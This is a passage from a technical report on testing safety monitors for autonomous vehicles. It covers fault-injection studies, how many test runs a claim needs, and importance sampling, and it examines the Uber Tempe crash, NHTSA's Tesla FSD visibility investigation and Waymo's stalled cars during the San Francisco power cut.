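2. For each frame, it calculates a safety potential δ, the distance the car can travel without hitting anything minus its stopping distance. The car is safe while δ is positive. The control barrier function for the delivery vehicle measures the same margin.
3. It models the software as a Bayesian network, a diagram that links each variable to the variables that influence it and gives the probabilities of its values. The links follow the software's own structure and span three successive time steps. The researchers trained the network on runs with and without random faults.
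4. To assess a fault, it sets the affected variable to the faulty value and cuts the links from that variable's usual causes, because the fault now determines it. Variables that the fault cannot influence keep their recorded values. The network then predicts the car's most likely speed and direction at the next step.
5. It recalculates δ from this prediction. If δ was positive and is now zero or negative, the fault goes on the list for a full simulation.

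DriveFI found 561 safety-critical faults across three scenarios in under four hours. Simulating them took about 54 more hours, and 460 of them (82%) caused a hazard. These 460 faults occurred in only 68 of the 7,200 frames. The critical moments typically came when the software first registered a pedestrian or when the car began to brake.

The random tests are not an entirely fair comparison. Among 5,000 faults drawn evenly from all 295,200 possibilities in the three scenarios, about eight should have caused hazards. The random tests probably found none partly because many of their faults were milder. In 2,400 of them, the researchers flipped bits in the graphics processor running NVIDIA's system, whereas the guided search often forced Apollo's variables to extreme values. Persistent faults could also cause hazards without guided search, such as when the researchers held the throttle at its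 maximum for 30 consecutive frames.

Jha and colleagues injected faults into the driving system, not a separate monitor. A tester could adapt the method by first making the policy fail, then searching for the moments when a monitor fault would turn a positive δ negative. Because the network predicts only one step ahead, the adapted method would suit sudden faults better than slow drift.

### Injected hallucinations

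In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026, first posted in 2025), Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues corrupted the information that a simulated car's perception software passes to its controller. They call these errors hallucinations, regardless of which sensor or program caused them. The car had to cross a one-way street through a gap between five other cars, which had the right of way.

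The researchers ran 8,695 simulations without injected errors and 9,661 with them. Injecting errors roughly tripled the odds of a collision, from about 1 in 100. The odds were about five times as high when the software missed a car or had a blind region, 2.5 times when it perceived cars at the wrong angle, 2.2 times when it perceived a car that did not exist, and 1.8 times when its information arrived late.

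These averages hide large differences between severities.

| What varied | No clear change in the odds of a collision | Higher odds |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 0.29 s | 0.58 s (3.0 times) |
| Rotation of perceived positions to the right | 5° | 10° (4.1 times), 20° (5.3), 25° (7.2) |
| Chance that the error occurs | 1%, 5% | 10% (2.4 times), 25% (3.5), 50% (8.5) |

Harm therefore starts to rise at a delay between 0.29 and 0.58 seconds. Rotations to the left had no clear effect on collisions at any angle, probably because of the direction of the traffic. A tester who tried only leftward rotations might have concluded that this fault was harmless.

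The researchers also measured the smallest distance between the car and the others, but the injected errors alone cannot explain the result. The distance averaged 8.62 m without injection and about 1.6 m less with it, even when an error had only a 1% chance of occurring. In some tests, any error that occurred lasted for the whole run. The chance of an error in those tests averaged 18%, so about 82% of the runs contained no error. Even if the distance had been zero in every run with an error, the overall average would still have been about 7.05 m, but the reported average is 6.89 m. Runs with the injector active at zero severity could have helped to find what else differed between the runs with and without injection. That difference might also have affected the collision odds, although these stayed close to normal when errors were rare.

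The simulated car had no separate monitor, so the experiment measured how the controller responds to bad information. The same kinds of errors would be useful for testing a monitor, particularly if the tester can inject them into the monitor and the controller separately.

### A monitor for whole missions

Tsai and Hariri's monitor checks whether a car is driving safely and whether it can still complete its mission. The mission is to pass certain checkpoints and reach a goal without entering restricted areas or exceeding a budget. The researchers injected faulty high-level commands, such as skipping a checkpoint, and simulated 108 runs for each type of monitor.

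With no monitor, the car completed 44% of its missions. The rate was the same with a Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety, because that monitor could not detect when a safe manoeuvre would make the mission impossible. With the mission-level monitor, the car completed 73%, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

All the faults were in the commands, and the monitor worked normally. But one experiment resembles a degradation curve, because the researchers varied how many steps ahead the monitor looked.

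| Steps ahead | Missions completed | Average fallback activations per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 16.8 |
| 2 | 54% | 15.4 |
| 4 | 72% | 5.2 |
| 6 | 73% | 5.5 |
| 8 | 73% | 5.5 |

If an overloaded computer forced the monitor to look fewer steps ahead, going from eight steps to four would make almost no difference, but going from four to two would lower performance by 18 percentage points. Testing three steps would help locate the drop.

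The fallback started in all 30 of the monitor's failed missions but did not save any of them. The monitor detected the problem late or not at all in only nine of these missions, so better detection alone would still leave many of the failures.

### A supervisor on a real car

Conejo, Puig and colleagues (2024), in *Behavior Trees in Functional Safety Supervisors for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a monitor on a real Renault Mégane. The monitor is a behaviour tree, a hierarchy of checks and actions that a program works through in a fixed order. They generate it automatically from the fault trees and hazard tables that engineers already prepare for ISO 26262. It checks for the most dangerous hazards first and responds to each with a prescribed action, such as emergency braking.

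After trials in simulation, the researchers drove the car normally and then injected faults, in 47 tests with one fault and 33 with several. The supervisor identified the right fault in 94% of cases on average and gave false alarms in 2% of fault-free cases. Average detection times ranged from 0.098 to 0.147 seconds, depending on the fault, and the researchers counted any detection slower than 0.5 seconds as a miss. In one test, they injected a constant steering command that pushed the car off its path. The supervisor triggered the emergency brake, and the car stopped a little over a second after the detection.

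In most of its errors, the supervisor misidentified one fault as another, which can matter because its response depends on the diagnosis. It can also identify only one fault at a time, so if two occur together, it responds to whichever it checks first.

The supervisor worked properly throughout the tests, so the detection rate and times are those of a healthy monitor. Further tests could repeat the same vehicle faults while delaying or freezing the supervisor's inputs, or disabling one of its checks.

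### Tests that put faults into the monitor

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) added noise to a monitor that watches for changes in the data a deployed model receives. In a test on medical images, the researchers increased the noise from 0 to 0.75 in three steps. The total cost of operation rose by 11%, and the average number of safety violations rose from zero to one and then two. The decline was gradual because the noisy monitor only suggested when to intervene. A separate check still had to confirm that normal operation was safe, which limited the damage.

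Zhou and colleagues tested their glucose monitors with noisy inputs and with small input errors designed to mislead them. A tester who cannot see a monitor's internal workings can train a substitute on the monitor's recorded inputs and outputs, find errors that mislead the substitute, and try them on the real monitor. This can reveal weaknesses that random noise probably would not.

### How many runs a test needs

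Suppose the true chance of harm in each run is p. The chance of seeing no harm in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3,

upper bound ≈ 3/n

To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester therefore needs about 3,000 runs without any harm. If one run causes harm, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs about 4,700 runs in total. Likewise, if the Renault had passed all 80 tests, the result would have shown only that the miss rate was below about 4%.

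Each run for the delivery vehicle should be a demand, meaning a case where the policy fails to brake for a pedestrian. Testing five of the listed monitor faults at ten severities each gives 50 settings, and 3,000 runs per setting gives 150,000 runs in total.

At one minute per run, 100 parallel copies of a simulator would finish 150,000 runs in 25 hours. Running the actual driving computer in a simulated world takes much longer. Yuan and Kurdahi (2026), in *FaultGene*, allow 12 minutes for each such run, including setup. At that rate, the same 150,000 runs would take one test rig about 3.4 years. Their tool uses a language model to write test scenarios and reduces preparation from 12 hours to ten minutes per fault type. For five fault types, that would save about 59 hours, compared with 30,000 hours of test runs.

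A staged plan needs far fewer runs.

| Stage | Settings | Runs per setting | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan every fault at every severity | 50 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Search around the steepest rise for each fault | 25 | 200 | 5,000 |
| Confirm the highest severity the claim allows for each fault | 5 | 3,000 | 15,000 |

The total is 25,000 runs, a sixth of the full plan. Confirming the ten possible pairs at their highest allowed severities would add 30,000 runs. Testing every combination of severities for those pairs, at 3,000 runs per combination, would take three million.

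The savings depend on harm never falling as a fault gets worse. If that holds, success at the highest allowed severity also covers the milder ones. It may not hold if, for example, a dead sensor triggers a safe stop but a slightly noisy one doesn't. The scan is a rough check of this, since 100 runs without harm rule out only harm rates above about 3%. The confirmation stage also needs new runs, because the scan results that led a tester to pick a severity may have been good by chance.

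A system can fail this kind of test even if its true rate of harm is below the permitted rate. If the true rate is 0.05%, half the permitted rate, the system has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 runs without harm. At 0.01%, the chance is 74%. The designers therefore need a system considerably safer than the claim requires, or a larger test that allows for some harmful runs. They should choose the number of runs in advance, because extending a test after a bad result until it passes makes the stated confidence too high.

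The 95% confidence level also applies to each setting separately. To be 95% confident in all 50 bounds at once, a tester needs about 6,900 runs per setting. The runs have to be independent and represent the conditions in the claim. Repeating ten scenarios 300 times each, with tiny variations, provides little evidence about other scenarios.

### Finding failures and estimating their frequency

Guided search can find failures with far fewer runs, but it doesn't measure how often they occur. In DriveFI's tests, 82% of the selected faults caused a hazard, but that isn't the chance that a fault on the road would cause one. The 460 hazardous faults are about 0.16% of the possible faults in the three scenarios, and that would be the probability of harm only if every fault were equally likely.

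*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. A method that is good at finding failures can be poor at estimating their probability. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that searches for failures tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most severe, and leave other kinds unexplored.

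Importance sampling makes it possible to test dangerous conditions more often and still estimate the true rate. Each harmful run gets a weight, which is the probability of its conditions in service, p(x), divided by their probability in the test, q(x). The estimate is

rate of harm ≈ (1/n) × sum of p(x)/q(x) over the harmful runs

Suppose 2% of demands in service occur in fog, but the tester does 500 runs in fog and 500 in clear weather. If 30 of the runs in fog and one in clear weather end in a collision, the raw collision rate is 3.1%. The weights are 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 in fog and 0.98/0.5 = 1.96 in clear weather, so the estimated rate in service is (30 × 0.04 + 1 × 1.96)/1,000, or about 0.32%. The single collision in clear weather accounts for more than half of this estimate, so the tester should do more runs in clear weather before relying on it.

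When each simulation takes a lot of computation, testers can fit a faster statistical model to a small number of runs and apply importance sampling to that model, as *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) does. The estimate can be much too low if the model misses a region where failures occur. Importance sampling, with or without such a model, also requires testers to know how often each condition and fault occurs in service, and operators often don't have this information for silent monitor faults.

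Farooqui and Sangchoolie suggest searching for the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour, then injecting faults near it. For a monitor, this would concentrate test runs where a small fault is most likely to matter. The tester would still need weighted or randomly chosen runs to estimate the rate of harm.

### What simulation leaves untested

A simulation on ordinary computers can miss faults that depend on the vehicle's hardware. Yuan and Kurdahi mention timing variations, irregular program scheduling and errors in the embedded computer. A monitor that always responds within 50 milliseconds on a workstation may take longer when it shares a small, hot processor with the policy. Running the vehicle's real computer in a simulated world can reveal such faults.

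Yuan and Kurdahi report fault-injection tests in which a driving system lost between 1% and 10% of its camera frames. Its success rate fell from 99.6% to 94.2% when following another vehicle, but from 97.1% to 54.6% when overtaking. The faults affected the driving system, not a separate monitor. The results show that the same fault can reduce the success rate slightly in one manoeuvre and sharply in another, so a monitor test also needs to cover difficult manoeuvres.

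The simulation may be inaccurate. DriveFI's motion model ignores skidding, and Nascimento and colleagues derived the car's perception from the simulator's exact positions rather than from realistic sensor data. If the simulated brakes are 10% stronger than the delivery vehicle's, the real vehicle needs 11 m to stop from 10 m/s, rather than the simulated 10 m. Harm then begins at a delay 0.1 seconds shorter than the simulation predicts.

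Tests on a closed track with a dummy pedestrian can check the braking distance, the sensors and the timing of the whole chain. They are too slow to establish a rate below 0.1%, so testers can use them to check a few points on the simulated curve, especially on either side of a steep rise. If a vehicle with an extra 100-millisecond delay stops in the simulation but hits the dummy on the track, the engineers have to correct the simulator and repeat the affected runs.

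Fault injection tests only the faults on its list, however many times it is run. For example, a simulation that always delivers the monitor's alarm to the brakes cannot reveal failures caused by a loose connector or a software update that sends the alarm elsewhere. Testers can add such faults to the list after they occur in service, then rerun the old scenarios with them.

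## What road incidents show

A real incident can reveal a fault that nobody thought to inject in testing, but few incidents have enough public detail to reconstruct what the monitor did. In Tempe, Arizona, engineers had switched off one monitor, and the person they relied on as another was distracted. In a series of Tesla crashes, a monitor apparently did not detect that the car's cameras were impaired. In San Francisco, the monitor was a team of people who received more requests than they could answer.

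### Tempe: the braking system that Uber switched off

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The car, a Volvo XC90, ran Uber's own driving software, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and cameras.

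Three things could have protected the woman from an error by the driving software. The first was Volvo's factory system, which warns the driver of a collision and brakes automatically. It switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

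The second was an emergency routine in Uber's software. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by up to 5 m/s² each second. If preventing a collision required more than this, the routine suppressed braking for one second while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber said it did this because it was worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. If it still could not prevent the collision after the delay, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact.

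The third was the operator. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to log events. It then gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars.

| Time before impact | Speed | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Detected the woman by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | about 44.7 mph | Reclassified her repeatedly as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and never predicted that she would enter the car's path |
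| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | Planned to steer around an unknown object |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | Recognised the emergency and suppressed braking |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | Sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown |

The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The driving software began making errors long before the emergency. Each time it reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

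The one-second delay was probably not the main reason the car failed to slow down. Stopping within the software's braking limits would have taken about 40 m, so the car had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. When the software recognised the emergency, only about 22 m remained. By a rough calculation, immediate braking within those limits would have reduced the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 mph, because the braking had to build up slowly. Braking at 7 m/s² from the start would have reduced it to about 18 mph. Both figures ignore the extra time the woman would have had to walk clear.

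Volvo's system might have prevented the crash. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's path and found that its system would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of them, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. However, the simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which the pedestrian function was supposed to work.

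With that system off, protection depended almost entirely on the operator. She looked down towards her phone six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. She had spent 34% of the driving time looking down. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, about 23 minutes earlier on the same stretch of road. Like other silent faults, her inattention had no visible effect until the policy made a dangerous error.

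The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators.

Uber resumed testing on public roads nine months later, with Volvo's system switched on. Its engineers had resolved the incompatibility by changing the frequency of Uber's radars and working with Volvo on rules for conflicting brake commands. The software now kept an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it. Uber also removed the one-second suppression, let braking build up four times as fast, and allowed hard braking even when a collision was unavoidable. It put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that triggered a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds.

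Uber reported that removing the suppression had not increased false alarms. But the company had also reduced the maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph, so this result does not rule out more false alarms at higher speeds.

### Tesla: cameras that have to detect their own impairment

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, drives the car under a person's supervision. In mid-2021, Tesla began to switch from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also introduced a "degradation detection system", a monitor designed to detect when the cameras' visibility is poor and warn the driver.

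The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has been investigating this monitor since October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the monitor either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles according to its opening document (NHTSA, 2026). The agency is still investigating these concerns and has not found that the cars have a defect.

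A late alert is of little use at high speed. If a car at 30 m/s (67 mph) approaches a stationary vehicle, the driver needs 1.5 seconds to react, and the car brakes at 7 m/s², then to avoid a collision the alert must come at least 1.5 + 30/(2 × 7), or about 3.6 seconds, before the car would reach the vehicle at its original speed.

The policy and the monitor depend on the same cameras. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Poor visibility therefore seems to have both caused the dangerous error and prevented the warning. A miss rate averaged over all driving would hide this problem, as in the earlier fog example.

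The remaining protection was the driver, but NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, raises the possibility that drivers did not realise that conditions had impaired FSD or that they had to intervene. A driver can see fog or glare but cannot see how much it affects the software. If FSD has coped with similar glare before, a driver who gets no alert may assume that it is coping again.

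Tesla started work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. By Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, and apparently would not have affected the other six. Tesla also said in April 2025 that a new method of processing camera data, "direct photon counting", eliminates the effect of glare. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

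In its July letter, NHTSA asks for measurements that would settle much of this. Tesla has to state how long FSD takes, in each kind of poor visibility, to recognise the condition, alert the driver and hand over control. NHTSA also wants the background to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla knew about the limits of cameras. The title suggests that radar would have helped, but does not show how much.

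A monitor can also get worse because its alarm becomes easier to miss. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report, says NHTSA's investigation covers Tesla's 2024 decision to change the degradation alert from red to yellow and remove its sound. A silent alert may annoy drivers less, but a driver who is looking away will probably miss it.

Tesla asked for more time to reply. NHTSA moved the deadline for eight of the answers to 23 September in its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August. Those answers include the crash details, the photon-counting tests and the material on radar. The investigation was still open then, so nobody outside Tesla and the agency could judge how often the monitor fails.

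### San Francisco: cautious cars and a blocked city

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and that the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests.

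In this case the monitor was the team of remote assistants, who were slow to respond. A car that has asked for confirmation stays where it is until someone answers, so the system fails closed.

Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi passenger services, that the first traffic lights went dark around noon and its cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level and answers took longer to arrive. Waymo suspended the service less than an hour later, at about 5:55 p.m. A service can decline this quickly when a queue approaches its capacity.

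Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day. Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, about two per car. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Officials said at a city hearing in March that people had to move more than 60 cars by hand (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as congestion, so the confirmation requests do not explain all of them.

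The delays also affected people who were not Waymo passengers. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another delayed a public transport vehicle by 41 minutes. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, which stopped new rides but did not remove cars from the street.

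The emergency services had a Waymo phone line for such problems, but it was overloaded too. Dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m., and one spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. The power cut had increased demand for both remote assistance and the phone line for stuck cars, so the backup slowed down when the city needed it.

Each car's decision to wait was reasonable on its own. Suppose an unconfirmed crossing has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $1,000,000 of harm, which is $10 on average. On a quiet street, waiting two minutes might cost $1, so the car should wait. If the car is holding up 30 other vehicles at $1 each, waiting costs $31 and the car should go, even though the crossing is just as dangerous. An ambulance in the queue would raise the cost much more. The software on a single car cannot make this comparison without data on how its waiting affects the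 traffic around it.

Stanford's Center for Internet and Society also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures of the event. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote assistants handle each car independently. The fleet as a whole therefore needs a monitor that counts waiting cars and can suspend the service before the streets fill up.

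### What Waymo and regulators changed

Waymo has added an internal alarm for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. Waymo can also mark a region as having a power cut. According to Wang's report, cars there no longer need to ask remote assistance at dark traffic lights.

Letting cars cross without confirmation removes the bottleneck, but it also removes a check when crossings may be unusually dangerous. Whether that is safe depends on how often the assistants would have prevented a mistake. If they would have corrected one crossing in 1,000, then 7,000 unconfirmed crossings would include about seven mistakes. If they almost always approved the car's plan, the confirmations added delay and very little safety. Waymo could find out by comparing the cars' proposals with the assistants' answers in its records.

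The regulator's response has been slower. San Francisco asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, joint exercises with city agencies, and data on where and for how long cars stop. In May 2026, CPUC staff asked Waymo how it protects riders and the public during major disruptions. On 14 August they approved its expansion to more of California (CPUC, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing the December power cut. The staff replied that the objection was outside the scope of their review. They left wider policy to a separate rulemaking and the cars' road safety to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.

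Other events have also stopped the cars. *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that the mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies after gridlock involving Waymo cars on 4 July. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026), published the same month, describes proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service there again on 18 November after cars got stuck on flooded streets. A fix for dark traffic lights does not help with a flood, but limits on how many cars may be waiting at once would cover even causes that nobody has predicted.

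### Why counts of stops and takeovers are hard to interpret

It would be useful to know how often such events come from a faulty policy and how often from a faulty monitor. California collects data on "stoppage events", which it defines as stops of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. But Waymo says it cannot always tell whether the help was necessary unless an expert reviews the stop.

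A count of stoppages mixes different faults. One car may stop because its software cannot work out what to do, which is a policy fault, while another may have the right plan but wait ten minutes for confirmation, which is a monitor fault. To separate them, a company would have to record the action the car proposed, the times of the request and the answer, and whether the answer changed the action. The time between request and answer would measure the monitor's delay, and reviewers could check the changed actions for policy errors.

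Disengagements, in which a person takes over or the software hands over control, have the same weakness. Uber's operators could mark a takeover as "Critical" if the situation was potentially hazardous or as "Autonomy" if it was not. These labels indicate how serious the policy's error was, but not whether an automatic monitor would have caught it. A fall in takeovers could mean that the policy improved or that the operator stopped paying attention.

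### Cases that nobody reports

Whether a degraded monitor leaves any trace depends mostly on what else happens during the trip.

| What the policy does | What the degraded monitor does | What people usually record |
|---|---|---|
| Drives safely | Nothing | Nothing |
| Drives safely | Raises a false alarm | Perhaps a needless stop or a complaint |
| Errs dangerously | Catches the error | Perhaps an intervention |
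| Errs dangerously, but nobody is in the way | Misses the error | Usually nothing |
| Errs dangerously and hits someone | Misses the error | A crash report |

Suppose a fleet makes 100,000 trips with a degraded monitor. On 100 of them, the policy makes a dangerous error that the monitor misses, and five of these errors end in a crash. An investigator who reads only the crash reports sees five trips with a degraded monitor, all of which ended in a crash, although only five in 100,000 such trips did. To find out how much the fault increased the risk, the investigator also needs the crash rate on comparable trips with a healthy monitor.

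According to the Tempe report, Uber's fleet had already travelled the 11.2-mile test route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. The cars probably made many of those trips with Volvo's braking system off and without harming anyone. This record was not good evidence that the arrangement was safe, because it mainly reflected how rarely the software and the operator both failed when a pedestrian was in the car's path.

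Selection also makes failures look more abrupt than they are. If a monitor's delay gradually uses up a safety margin, no one files a report until the margin is gone, and the report then describes a sudden crash. Each of the three cases covers only one or a few severities of one fault in one system, so they cannot be combined into a degradation curve. The power cut comes closest to providing one, because the same fleet coped at first and then failed once requests rose at about 5 p.m. But Waymo has published only the times of these changes, not the number of requests or how long the answers took.

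Even serious cases can be missing from the records. NHTSA writes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have caused the relevant crashes to be under-reported. Senator Markey's office says that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it, so automatic records may leave out some of the worst accidents. San Francisco's agencies say that their count for the power cut is too low because staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork.

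Companies also control much of the data. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes a January hearing at which Waymo declined to give the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets. The company released the total three weeks later but kept the location and duration of each stop confidential. Without those details, the city cannot tell which stops blocked an emergency route and which were harmless.
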